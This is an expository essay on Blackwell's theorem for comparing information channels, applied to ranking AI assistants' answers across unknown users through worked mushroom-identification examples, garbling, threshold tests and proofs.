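# Blackwell's ordering of information structures as a way to rank AI answers without knowing the recipient

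## What does it mean to rank two sources of answers without knowing who will use them?

Blackwell's ordering, named after the American statistician David Blackwell, compares sources of information by what people can do with them. One source ranks at least as high as another if everyone with a decision to make, whatever their prior beliefs and goals, could do at least as well with the first as with the second. This is true exactly when the second source amounts to the first with noise added, according to a theorem from the early 1950s. The ordering is partial. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked because some people would do better with one and some with the other.

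A ranking that doesn't depend on the user would appeal to anyone who has to compare AI systems. The maker of a chatbot does not know who will ask it about a rash, a lease or a mushroom, what that person already believes, or what they could do about it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, and no single set of beliefs and goals represents them all. One could assume a typical user, or an average over users, but the ranking would then be only as good as that assumption.

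A similar difficulty comes up in AI safety with an old proposal to build oracles, systems that only answer questions and never act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes such a system, concedes that the system's answers would still affect the world by informing its users' decisions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats this as the purpose of an oracle: people consult one because they want its answers to influence them. How much an oracle can influence events therefore seems to depend on who uses its answers.

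In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) asks how much control a person loses to an adviser that can only talk, and seeks a measure of power that avoids this dependence. The measure must be "prior-free", meaning that it doesn't rely on a probability distribution over what people might want. Critics had identified that assumption as the weak point of earlier theorems about power-seeking AI. Oberman starts from a Blackwell-type comparison, in which one situation gives a person at least as much power as another if the person could do at least as well in it whatever their goals. Some situations can't be ranked this way. For example, someone wealthy but housebound and someone poor but mobile each have an advantage that the other lacks. Oberman compares people's situations, not the answers they receive. To rank the answers themselves, we need Blackwell's original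 setting, which requires a few definitions.

### States, channels and value

The *state* is the unknown fact on which the outcome of a decision depends. The *recipient* is whoever sees the answer and then chooses an action. The recipient's *prior* is the probability they assign to each state before seeing the answer. A *channel*, also called an experiment, information structure or signal structure, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer in each state. An *answer* is one output drawn from the channel. Most papers call an answer a signal.

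With finitely many states and answers, a channel is a table with a row for each state and a column for each answer. Each entry is the probability of that answer when that state is the true one, so every row sums to 1. Once someone has fixed the question and the states that matter, such a table can describe how an AI system answers. The system's architecture and tone affect the table only if they change how often it gives each answer in each state.

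After an answer, the recipient replaces the prior with a *posterior*. Bayes' rule gives the recipe: multiply the prior probability of each state by the probability of that answer in that state, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. What the recipient does next depends on the *decision problem*, which consists of a set of actions and a payoff for each action in each state. The *value* of a channel is the highest expected payoff that the recipient can reach by choosing an action after each answer:

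$$V=\sum_{y}\,\max_{a}\,\sum_{s}\,p(s)\,C(y\mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here p(s) is the prior probability of state s, C(y | s) is the probability of answer y in that state, and u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in that state. For a given answer and action, the inner sum adds up the payoffs over the states, each weighted by the probability that the state and the answer occur together. The maximum picks the best action for that answer, and the outer sum adds the results over all answers. Because the maximum is inside the sum over answers, the recipient can choose a different action for each answer. Someone who gets no answer has to pick one action for all cases. A channel never has a lower value than silence, because the recipient could ignore the answers and take that same action every time.

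*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022), a set of lecture notes, defines the value as this quantity minus the payoff without an answer. For a given recipient, the amount subtracted is the same for every channel, so the ranking does not change.

### Two people and a mushroom

Suppose a mushroom is either edible or poisonous, and the recipient thinks the two are equally likely. An AI assistant looks at a photograph of the mushroom and answers "edible" or "poisonous". It is right 80% of the time when the mushroom is edible and 80% of the time when it is poisonous.

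The first recipient is a quiz player who earns 1 for naming the state correctly and 0 otherwise. The probability that the mushroom is edible and the answer is "edible" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability that it is poisonous and the answer is still "edible" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The player should therefore guess edible after hearing "edible", which contributes 0.4 to the channel's value. The answer "poisonous" likewise contributes 0.4. The channel is worth 0.8 to the quiz player, compared with 0.5 for guessing without an answer.

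QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, uses the same channel to show how answers change beliefs. One answer raises the probability of the first state to 0.8, and the other lowers it to 0.2. Each answer comes half the time, so the average posterior is 0.5, the same as the prior. The average posterior equals the prior for every channel and every prior, if the recipient follows Bayes' rule.

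A forager with the same prior receives the same answers. Eating an edible mushroom is worth 1, eating a poisonous one is worth −5, and leaving it in the ground is worth 0. With no answer, eating has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the forager leaves it. The answer "edible" raises the forager's belief that the mushroom is edible from 50% to 80%, but eating still has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the forager leaves it. The forager also leaves it after "poisonous". The channel therefore has a value of 0, because no answer changes what the forager does. Eating becomes worthwhile only once the probability of edible reaches 5/6, or about 83%. The forager is an example of a *threshold recipient*, someone with two actions who acts when the probability of one state reaches a fixed level.

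A second, cautious assistant answers "edible" for half of the edible mushrooms and "poisonous" for the other half and all of the poisonous ones. The quiz player's value is now 0.25 from the answer "edible" plus 0.5 from the answer "poisonous", or 0.75, which is a little less than with the first assistant. The forager can safely eat whenever the answer is "edible", which happens a quarter of the time, so the forager's value is 0.25, up from zero with the first assistant. The quiz player should therefore choose the first assistant and the forager the second.

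People usually compare AI systems by accuracy, which is in effect the quiz player's payoff. A benchmark that reports the share of correct answers therefore reports the value of a channel to one particular recipient, who gains equally from every correct answer, loses equally from every mistake and can do no better than follow the answer given. In an exercise in Liang's notes, a channel is right 75% of the time in each state, and the recipient sees two independent answers from it. If the two agree, the posterior probability of the state they name is 90%. If they disagree, it is back at 50%. The second answer is informative but worth nothing to the quiz player, who scores 0.75 with one answer or two, because it either leaves the best guess unchanged or makes both guesses equally good. A single answer is worth nothing to the forager, but two answers of "edible" raise the probability of edible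 to 90%, where eating has an expected payoff of 0.4. Both answers are "edible" five times in sixteen, so the pair is worth 0.125 to the forager.

An assistant's value depends on the user's prior as well as their payoffs. Suppose a quiz player knows the wood well and starts out 90% sure that the mushroom is edible. If the first assistant answers "poisonous", the player's confidence falls to about 69%, so the best guess is still "edible". The assistant is therefore worth nothing to this player, although it raises the score of a player with an even prior from 0.5 to 0.8.

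### Asking for agreement from everyone

If no single recipient can settle the ranking, we can require all possible recipients to agree on it. A channel *dominates* another if its value is at least as high in every decision problem and for every prior. Two channels are *incomparable* if neither dominates the other, as with the two mushroom assistants. Liang also mentions ordering channels by their value in one fixed decision problem, or by how hard their information is to produce or process. Of these approaches, only dominance ranks channels by usefulness in a way that holds for a stranger.

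To compare two channels for every payoff and every prior, it is enough to compare them in all decision problems at one prior p that gives every state some probability. The prior and the payoff appear in the value formula only multiplied together. A recipient with another prior q therefore gets the same value from every channel as a recipient with prior p whose payoffs in each state s are multiplied by q(s)/p(s). Those rescaled payoffs define another decision problem, which the comparison at p already covers. Liang sets the proof as an exercise.

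Often, users would not all agree on which source is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, concludes that without dominance "there is no context-free ranking", and adds that this is the correct conclusion and not a limitation of the approach. Its example is medical classification, where the practical value of what someone has learned depends on how probable a disease must be before it makes sense to intervene. Likewise, in the mushroom example, a single score for the two assistants could match the quiz player's ranking or the forager's, but not both.

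### A single answer has no rank

The value formula averages over all the answers a channel might give, so it ranks channels before anyone knows which answer will come. It does not determine whether one particular answer is better than another.

Suppose that both assistants look at the same mushroom and answer "edible". The first assistant's answer brings the probability that the mushroom is edible to 80%, while the cautious assistant's answer makes it certain. The difference comes from how often each assistant calls a poisonous mushroom edible, which the recipient can't tell from the word itself. If both answer "poisonous", the first assistant's answer is more decisive, because it leaves a 20% chance that the mushroom is edible, compared with one in three for the cautious assistant's. The cautious assistant's value depends only on the average over its two answers.

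Dominance compares expected payoffs, so a recipient can also do worse on a particular occasion with the better channel. The first assistant dominates silence, but its answer is wrong one time in five, and a quiz player who follows it then earns nothing, when a coin toss might have done better.

The economist Paul Milgrom published an ordering in 1981, presented in Liang's notes, that ranks single answers and also works without knowing the recipient's prior. When the states are arranged from low to high, one answer is "more favorable" than another if, for every prior, it shifts the recipient's posterior towards the higher states, so that the probability of exceeding any given level is at least as large. This holds if the probability of the first answer divided by that of the second never falls as the state gets higher. With edible as the higher state, the first assistant's "edible" is more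 favorable than its "poisonous", since the ratio is 4 when the mushroom is edible and 1/4 when it is not. But the ordering ranks answers by how good the news is, not by how useful it is, and "poisonous" is the more useful answer for someone about to eat a doubtful mushroom.

One transcript cannot place an AI system in Blackwell's ordering. That requires the whole table of how often the system gives each answer in each state, which an evaluator fills in by asking it many questions with known answers and counting its responses.

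### Where the comparison came from

H. F. Bohnenblust, L. S. Shapley and S. Sherman introduced the idea of comparing sources of information by what every decision maker could achieve with them. It appeared in *Reconnaissance in Game Theory*, a report that RAND's *H. F. Bohnenblust* publication page dates to 1949. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, credited the three for the definition, citing a private communication. He used no prior. He listed the expected loss in each state separately and called one experiment more informative than another if every list of losses attainable with the second was attainable with the first. He proved that an experiment is more informative than any noisier version of itself. He could prove the converse, that a less informative experiment is always a noisier version of the more informative one, only for two states. He noted Sherman's remark that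 part of the two-state result was already present, "somewhat disguised", in a 1934 book on inequalities by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

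## When is one channel at least as good as another for every recipient?

One channel is at least as good as another for every possible recipient exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second. We can therefore show that one channel dominates another by finding such noise, without considering recipients.

### Adding noise to an 80% assistant

The first mushroom assistant is right 80% of the time in each state. If a faulty connection flips each of its answers with probability 1/4, the user sees the right answer when the assistant was right and the connection didn't flip its answer, or when the assistant was wrong and the connection did. The total probability is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, so the user in effect has an assistant that is right 65% of the time in each state.

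The 65% channel is a *garbling* of the 80% channel, meaning that random changes to the answers, made without looking at the state, turn one into the other. A table called the noise matrix describes the changes. Its entry M(z | y) is the probability of replacing answer y with answer z, so each of its rows sums to 1. If the original channel is C, the garbled channel D is

$$D(z\mid s)=\sum_{y}C(y\mid s)\,M(z\mid y)$$

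M cannot depend on the state s. If it could, it could flip only the wrong answers and turn the 80% assistant into a perfect one, and every channel would count as at least as good as every other.

QuantEcon describes a family of channels in which this kind of noise is easy to track. Each channel reveals the state with probability θ and otherwise picks an answer at random. The 80% assistant has θ = 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8, and the 65% channel has θ = 0.3. Passing the answers of one such channel through another multiplies their θs. Getting from 0.6 to 0.3 therefore takes noise with θ = 0.5, which leaves an answer unchanged three times in four. Within this family, the more accurate channel always dominates.

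Noise can also merge answers. Another of QuantEcon's channels has three answers, labeled here "edible", "unsure" and "poisonous". Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the edible state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the poisonous state. Replacing each "unsure" with "edible" or "poisonous" by coin toss gives a two-answer channel that is right 75% of the time. Adding noise to this channel can't recover the original. With an even prior, the original answer "edible" raises the probability of edible to 6/7, or about 86%, while neither answer from the two-answer channel raises the probability of either state above 75%.

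The definition compares only the two tables of probabilities, so nobody needs to have actually made the second channel from the first. Two companies could train their assistants separately, and if one were right 80% of the time and the other 65%, the first would still dominate. The second could still be useful to someone who already had the first, so Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, treats "more informative than" and "makes redundant" as separate relations. If the 65% answers are copies of the 80% answers with some flipped at random, they add nothing. But if the two assistants make their mistakes independently, the 65% assistant is useful to the forager as a second opinion. When both answer "edible", the probability of edible is 0.52/0.59, or about 88%, high enough for the forager to eat.

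### Four equivalent conditions

For channels with finitely many states and answers, Blackwell's theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. The second channel is a garbling of the first.
2. Whatever the available actions, a recipient of the first channel can achieve any state-by-state action probabilities that a recipient of the second can.
3. The first channel has at least as high a value as the second in every decision problem and for every prior.
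4. The posteriors from the first channel are a *mean-preserving spread* of the posteriors from the second. That is, they are more dispersed but have the same average.

Condition 3 is the definition of dominance. Condition 2 is about what a recipient can make happen, whether or not they would want it. A person who eats whenever the 80% assistant answers "edible" will eat 80% of the edible mushrooms and 20% of the poisonous ones. Those two percentages determine the person's expected payoff, and it makes no difference which answers led to which meals. In general, if π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, the expected payoff is

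$$\sum_{s}p(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

A channel helps a recipient by enlarging the set of tables π from which they can choose.

The 80% and 65% channels also illustrate condition 4. With an even prior, the posterior probability of edible is 0.8 or 0.2 after an answer from the first channel, and 0.65 or 0.35 after an answer from the second. Suppose you receive "edible" through the faulty connection, so your posterior is 0.65, and then learn what the assistant originally answered. Three times in four it was "edible", and your posterior rises to 0.8. Otherwise it was "poisonous", and your posterior drops to 0.2. The average is still 0.65, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If you receive "poisonous" instead, the two probabilities swap and the average stays at 0.35. The better channel therefore spreads each posterior of the worse one around the same average. As with values, this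 comparison can be made using any prior that gives every state some probability.

Two channels can also each be at least as good as the other. Suppose an assistant always says "poisonous" where the 80% assistant says "edible", and vice versa. It is right only 20% of the time, but swapping the words back is a permissible kind of noise, so the two assistants are equally valuable to anyone who knows which is which. Blackwell made this precise in 1951 by replacing every answer with the posterior it leads to from an even prior. This loses nothing of value to a decision maker, and it makes channels that differ only in their wording identical.

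### Why noise and dominance go together

One direction of the proof is easy. Suppose the second channel is a garbling of the first. A recipient with the first channel can then simulate the second by adding the noise themselves. They take each answer, draw a replacement using the noise matrix, and act as they would if the second channel had given them that replacement. In every state, they take each action with the same probability as they would with the second channel, so they get the same expected payoff. The first channel is therefore at least as good for any payoffs and any prior, and the recipient may do better by using the original answers.

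The argument also covers a recipient who has other information, such as a field guide to mushrooms. Blackwell showed in 1951 that if one channel is a garbling of another, it is still a garbling after each is combined with the same third channel, as long as the third channel's answers are independent of the others given the state. The recipient can reproduce the garbled combination by adding noise to the assistant's answers and leaving the field guide's information unchanged.

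The other direction is harder, because we have to show that a suitable noise matrix exists knowing only that nobody prefers the second channel. De Oliveira (2018) found a short proof in *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams*. Liang presents this proof, and Demuynck (2026) works through it in full for finite channels in *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem*.

We can take the second channel's answers as the actions in a game where the recipient announces one of them and receives a payoff that depends on the announcement and the state. A recipient of the second channel can announce the answer they see, which makes their table of action probabilities in each state the second channel itself. A recipient of the first channel has to choose an announcement, possibly at random, after each answer they see. Their rule for choosing gives the probability of each announcement after each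 answer, so it is a noise matrix. The tables they can achieve are therefore exactly the garblings of the first channel.

If the second channel D is one of these tables, we have found the noise. If not, we use the geometry of the set of achievable tables. We can treat each table as a point whose coordinates are its entries. The set of achievable points is bounded, since every entry is a probability. It is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. It is also convex: the recipient can toss a coin to decide which of two rules to follow, so the points on the line between any two achievable points are achievable too. A point outside a closed convex set can always be separated from it by a flat surface, called a separating hyperplane. In algebra, there are numbers u(z, s) such that

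$$\sum_{s}\sum_{z}u(z,s)\,D(z\mid s)\;>\;\max_{M}\sum_{s}\sum_{z}u(z,s)\sum_{y}C(y\mid s)\,M(z\mid y)$$

We can treat u(z, s) as the payoff for announcing z in state s, and give every state the same prior probability. Dividing both sides by the number of states turns them into expected payoffs. The left side is what a recipient of the second channel gets by announcing what they see, and the right side is the most that a recipient of the first channel can get. The second channel therefore has a higher value for a recipient with these payoffs and this prior. So whenever there is no noise matrix, the first channel does not dominate the second.

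We can draw the separation for the two mushroom assistants. Let x be the probability of eating an edible mushroom and y the probability of eating a poisonous one. With the 80% assistant, a person who always leaves the mushroom is at (0, 0), one who always eats it is at (1, 1), one who follows the answers is at (0.8, 0.2), and one who does the opposite is at (0.2, 0.8). By randomising among these strategies, a person can reach exactly the points in the parallelogram with these four corners. A person who follows the cautious assistant, which never calls a poisonous mushroom edible but misses half of the edible ones, is at (0.5, 0). This point is outside the parallelogram, so the cautious assistant is not a garbling of the 80% assistant.

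The forager gains 1 from eating an edible mushroom and loses 5 from eating a poisonous one. These payoffs give a line that separates the cautious assistant's point from the parallelogram, since x − 5y is 0.5 at the point and at most 0 in the parallelogram. Because the prior is even, the forager's expected payoffs are half these numbers, 0.25 with the cautious assistant and 0 with the other. Many other lines also separate the two, and anyone who gains 1 from an edible mushroom and loses more than 1.5 from a poisonous one would prefer the cautious assistant.

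Börgers gives another proof, based on a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and M. A. Girshick. If the first channel dominates, then for each table of payoffs there is some noise that lets its recipient match the recipient of the second channel. The difficulty is that this noise might differ from one table to the next, and the theorem requires a single noise matrix for all of them. Börgers treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses payoffs between 0 and 1 to make the first channel fall as far short of the second as possible, and the other chooses the noise to keep the shortfall small. In games of this kind it doesn't matter who moves first, so the player choosing the noise has one matrix that leaves no shortfall against any payoffs. If the first channel, garbled by this noise, gave some answer less often than the second channel in some state, a payoff for that answer in that state alone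 would create a shortfall. So no answer comes up less often in any state. Since the probabilities in each state sum to 1 in both channels, none can come up more often either, and the garbled channel is the same as the second.

We still need to connect condition 4 to the others. Given a noise matrix, Bayes' rule tells us how likely each original answer was given the altered one, as in the example of the faulty connection. These probabilities describe the spread in condition 4. To get from condition 4 back to condition 3, consider the best expected payoff a recipient can get at each posterior. Each action's expected payoff is linear in the posterior, so the best expected payoff is the maximum of several linear functions. Such a maximum is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or is flat, and spreading out a variable without changing its average never lowers the average of a convex function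 of it. A channel whose posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of another's is therefore at least as good for every recipient, which is condition 3.

Assuming finiteness shortens the proof but isn't essential. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) proves the equivalence for a more general class of channels. Its proof also uses answers as actions, and it adjusts the payoffs to account for the prior.

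### How little recipients have to differ

Real users have much more in common than the definition of dominance assumes, but sharing a prior and a set of actions would not make them agree on more pairs if their payoffs could still be anything. Perez (2017) proves this stronger version of the theorem in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem*. If every recipient with a given prior and set of actions does at least as well with the first channel, whatever their payoffs, then the second is a garbling of it, and so people with any other priors and actions would also do at least as well with the first. Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, set out the same framework with as many actions as there are answers.

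We can see why from the proof, which used a single prior, with all states equally likely, and a single set of actions, with one action for each answer of the second channel. Only the payoffs depended on where the hyperplane lay. The payoffs don't have to be extreme, since we can shift and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which channel the recipient prefers.

Even if all users agree about the probabilities and have the same options, the maker of an assistant can rank no more pairs of channels than if the users differed in every respect. If the assistant has two possible answers, this is true even when users have only two options, such as eating the mushroom or leaving it. To rank more pairs, the maker would have to know something about what the users want.

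Some restrictions on payoffs do allow more pairs to be ranked. Lämmel and Shikhman consider recipients who earn the same reward for a correct identification whatever the state, with all states equally likely. In one of their examples, two channels are each worth 3/4 of the reward to all such recipients, although neither is a garbling of the other. Apart from the labels on the answers, one is the cautious mushroom assistant and the other is an assistant that is right 75% of the time in each state. The quiz player with an even prior is indifferent between them. But the forager strictly prefers the cautious one, and someone who gains 1 from an edible mushroom and loses 0.8 from a poisonous one prefers the other, with an expected payoff of 0.275 rather than 0.25.

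*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) studies which restrictions on the set of recipients still allow a theorem like Blackwell's, in which agreement among recipients is equivalent to some form of random alteration. It describes each recipient by a function giving their best expected payoff at each posterior. An ordering has a theorem of this type exactly when it can be defined by a family of such functions that is closed under taking the maximum. This means that for any two recipients in the family, the family also includes one who can wait for the answer and then choose which of the two recipients' problems to face.

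The ranking does not depend on the recipient having a prior. In *Two Remarks on Blackwell's Theorem*, Lehrer and Shmaya (2008) consider a recipient who knows the payoffs and the channel but can't assign probabilities to the states. An opponent picks the state to minimize the recipient's expected payoff, so the recipient judges each channel by the expected payoff it guarantees. One channel is at least as good as another for all such recipients exactly when it is at least as good for all recipients with priors. Blackwell's 1951 paper contained a version of this equivalence, stated in terms of the largest expected loss in any state. A user who prepares for the worst and a user who weighs outcomes by their probability will therefore both find a channel at least as good as any garbling of it.

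### With two states, thresholds are enough

Many questions people ask an AI system, such as whether a mushroom is edible or whether code has a bug, have two answers that matter. For these questions, we can skip the noise matrix and consider only threshold recipients, who act once the probability of one state reaches a level t.

Suppose acting yields 1 − t if the mushroom is edible and −t if it is poisonous, while not acting yields 0. If p is the posterior probability that the mushroom is edible, the expected payoff from acting is p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. The recipient acts when this is positive, so their expected payoff is max(p − t, 0). The forager is a recipient of this type with t = 5/6 and all payoffs multiplied by six. To test for dominance, we average max(p − t, 0) over each channel's posteriors and check whether the first channel's average is at least as high as the second's for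 every t between 0 and 1. With an even prior, the averages for the 80% assistant, its 65% garbling and the cautious assistant are as follows.

| Threshold t | 80% assistant | 65% channel | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

The 80% assistant does at least as well as the 65% channel at every threshold. It does better than the cautious assistant at 0.3 and 0.5 but worse at 0.7 and 0.9, with the crossing at t = 0.6, so neither of those two dominates the other. At a threshold of 0.1 all three columns are equal because no answer from any of the channels brings the probability of edible below 10%, so the recipient always acts and the information makes no difference.

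It may seem surprising that such simple recipients can stand in for all the others, including people with dozens of options. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, shows step by step that any decision problem with two states breaks up into threshold problems. Suppose the forager has a third option, which is to pay an expert 0.6 to examine the mushroom and then eat it only if it is edible. The expected payoff of each option is a straight line in p: 0 for leaving the mushroom, p − 0.6 for hiring the expert, and 6p − 5 for eating it straight away. The best option is to leave it when p is below 0.6, to hire the expert between 0.6 and 0.88, and to eat it above that. The forager's best expected payoff is a line with two bends, and we can write it as

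$$v(p)=\max(p-0.6,\,0)+5\,\max(p-0.88,\,0)$$

At the first bend the slope rises from 0 to 1, and at the second it rises by another 5. The value that the forager with three options gets from any channel is therefore the sum of the values two threshold recipients get from it, one with a threshold of 0.6 and the other with a threshold of 0.88 and five times the stakes. A channel that is at least as good for both of them is also at least as good for the forager.

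More options add more bends, and each bend adds a threshold recipient to the sum. The recipient switches to an option only when it becomes better than the previous one, so the slope can only increase at a bend and each threshold recipient has a positive weight. The sum generally also includes a straight line. The line's average depends only on the average posterior, which equals the prior for every channel, so it cancels out of the comparison.

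With two states, we can test for dominance using only quiz players with different priors. A quiz player who thinks edible mushrooms are rare needs strong evidence before guessing "edible", and so behaves like a threshold recipient with a high t. The quiz player with an even prior got 0.8 from the 80% assistant and 0.75 from the cautious one. A quiz player who thinks that only 30% of mushrooms are edible still gets 0.8 from the first but gets 0.85 from the second. The two players therefore rank the assistants in opposite order, even though both care only about accuracy.

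### Other forms of the two-state test

Several tests in the literature are equivalent to the threshold test. In his 1951 paper, Blackwell used the distribution function F(x) of the posteriors, which is the probability that the posterior is at most x. The first channel dominates if the area under its distribution function from 0 to t is at least as large as the second channel's for every t. This area equals the average of max(t − p, 0), which is the payoff of someone who acts when the probability of the state is low. The two tests always agree because max(p − t, 0) − max(t − p, 0) equals p − t, and the average of p is the same for both channels. For the 80% assistant at t = 0.5, both averages are 0.15.

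Blackwell's proof of the two-state theorem used the areas to construct the spread directly. When we plot the area as a curve for each channel, the first channel's curve lies on or above the second's. A tangent to the upper curve cuts the lower curve at two points. We move each of the second channel's posteriors between those points to one of the two at random, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. This lifts the lower curve to the tangent line between the two points. Repeating this with more tangents brings the lower curve as close as we like to the upper one, and in the limit the second channel's posteriors have been spread out into the first channel's.

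Economists and computer scientists also speak of V-shaped payoffs. Plotted against p, the distance |p − t| between the posterior and the threshold is a V with its tip at t. Since max(p − t, 0) is half of |p − t| plus half of p − t, comparing the average distance from every tip is again the same test. V-shaped payoffs also appear in work on *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters their highest expected score when they report the probability they believe. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) uses the fact that with two states a family of V-shaped rules covers all proper scoring rules. A forecaster whose channel dominates another's can therefore expect at least as high a score under any proper rule, if both report their Bayesian posteriors.

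Börgers concludes that it is enough to compare the two curves at thresholds equal to the first channel's posteriors. Between two neighbouring ones of these posteriors, the first channel's curve is a straight line and the second channel's can only bend upwards, so if the second curve is no higher at both ends, it is no higher in between. The 80% assistant's posteriors are 0.2 and 0.8. The 65% channel ties with it at both, so the 80% assistant dominates the 65% channel. The cautious assistant scores 0.05 at t = 0.8, where the 80% assistant scores 0, so the 80% assistant does not dominate the cautious one.

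Blackwell showed in 1953 that with two states, the whole ordering can be described in terms of the two kinds of error in a hypothesis test. If the hypothesis is that a mushroom is poisonous, an error of the first kind is rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, which means eating a poisonous mushroom. An error of the second kind is failing to reject the hypothesis when it is false, which means leaving an edible one. The first channel dominates the second exactly when, for every rate of first-kind errors, its lowest achievable rate of second-kind errors is at least as low as the second channel's.

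Suppose someone is willing to eat 10% of the poisonous mushrooms they come across. With the 80% assistant, they can eat a random half of the mushrooms it calls edible, so they miss 60% of the edible ones. With the 65% channel, they can eat only two in seven of the mushrooms it calls edible, so they miss about 81%. With the cautious assistant, they can eat every mushroom it calls edible and a random tenth of the rest, so they miss 45%. As the 10% limit varies, the lowest achievable miss rate for each channel traces the lower edge of its figure, such as the parallelogram in the proof above. People who evaluate classifiers plot the same information as an ROC curve, which shows the share of positive cases detected at each rate of false alarms. One channel dominates another if its ROC curve is nowhere lower, allowing for random choices between points on the curve.

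### Three or more states

With more than two states, the posterior is no longer a single number, and QuantEcon warns that the threshold test does not carry over. The best expected payoff is a surface made of flat pieces, and in general it can't be built by adding up the surfaces of people with two actions. In 1953 Blackwell defined a series of weaker comparisons, each limited to decision problems with a given number of actions. With two states, these comparisons are all equivalent to the full ordering.

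Comparing the states two at a time isn't enough either. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with three states, which we can think of as a healthy plant, a plant with disease A and a plant with disease B. Two diagnostic systems each answer "A" or "B". The first answers "A" for 80% of plants with disease A, 20% of those with disease B and 50% of the healthy ones. For the second, these figures are about 73%, 40% and 50%.

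If we could rule out any one of the three states (healthy, disease A or disease B), the second system would be a garbling of the first. If we ruled out disease B, the noise would flip one answer in nine, and if we ruled out disease A, it would flip one in three. But no single noise matrix works for all three states, so the first system does not dominate the second.

A gardener with one treatment for both diseases would prefer the second system. Suppose the gardener gains 1 by treating a sick plant and loses 2 by treating a healthy one, and all three states are equally likely. The first system distinguishes the diseases well, but either of its answers leaves the probability that the plant is healthy at exactly one third, so the gardener expects to gain nothing from treating it. With the second system, the answer "A" lowers that probability to about 31%, and treating the plant becomes slightly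 worthwhile. The second system is worth 2/45, or about 0.04, to the gardener.

For any finite number of states, we can search for the noise matrix directly. Its entries must be at least zero, each row must sum to 1, and multiplying it by the first channel must give the second. These conditions are all linear, so the search is a linear program, which existing software can solve quickly and reliably. *A Note on Comparison of Error Correction Codes* (2007) mentions this method in the context of comparing codes for sending messages over noisy lines. Two channels with ten states and ten answers each would give a program with 100 unknowns and 110 equations, which is small by modern standards.

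If the second channel is a garbling of the first, each of its posteriors must be a weighted average of the first channel's posteriors. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) points out that this is much easier to check than garbling itself, because we only have to plot the posteriors and see whether one set lies within the region spanned by the other. But passing this test doesn't prove garbling, because the test ignores how often each answer occurs. For example, suppose an assistant identifies one mushroom in ten with certainty and answers "don't know" for the rest. With an even prior, its posteriors are 0, 0.5 and 1, which span the whole range, yet it is worth only 0.55 to the quiz player, compared with 0.8 for the 80% assistant.

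Liu proves that the quick check is sufficient if the first channel has as many answers as there are states and none of them is redundant, meaning that their posteriors are the corners of a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions. Each of the second channel's posteriors can then be written as a weighted average in only one way, and the frequencies are automatically correct. Liu also verified this theorem with the proof checker Lean. With two states and two answers, the first channel dominates exactly when the second channel's posteriors lie between the first's. The 65% channel's posteriors of 0.35 and 0.65 lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The cautious assistant's posteriors are 1/3 and 1, and 1 is outside that range. If we solve the equations anyway, the noise would have to change "poisonous" into "edible" with a probability of −1/6.

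When no noise matrix exists, the linear program's conditions are inconsistent, and by a standard result the software can return a set of numbers that establish this. These numbers define the separating hyperplane from the proof. If we treat them as payoffs, they describe a particular person who would do better with the second channel. An evaluator who compares two AI systems this way gets either a noise matrix that turns the supposedly better system's answers into the other's, or a specific user for whom the supposedly better system is worse.

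## Which AI answer channels can be ranked this way?

The tests for dominance start from a table of answer probabilities, and nobody has the full table for an AI system that answers in free text. We can estimate parts of it, and we can rank some pairs of channels without any table because we know that one channel's answers are derived from the other's.

### From a language model to a table

To describe an AI system as a channel, we fix a class of questions, such as "Can I eat the mushroom in this photograph?", and decide which states matter. Each text the system might produce counts as a separate answer with its own column in the table.

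The state affects the text only indirectly. Someone photographs a poisonous mushroom, the photograph goes into a prompt, and the model writes a text. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) sets out a similar chain from evidence to prompt to a distribution over responses. If x stands for the evidence, the channel is

$$C(y\mid s)=\sum_{x}P(x\mid s)\,Q(y\mid x)$$

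Here P(x | s) is the probability of evidence x in state s, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the system writes text y when given x.

Q depends only on the system. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Dixon 2026, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*). Anyone who can see these probabilities can calculate Q for a given text. But a commercial service may return only some of them, and the missing ones are unknown, not zero. If the model reasons at length before answering, the probability of the final text is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. In practice, we would have to estimate that average by asking the same question many times.

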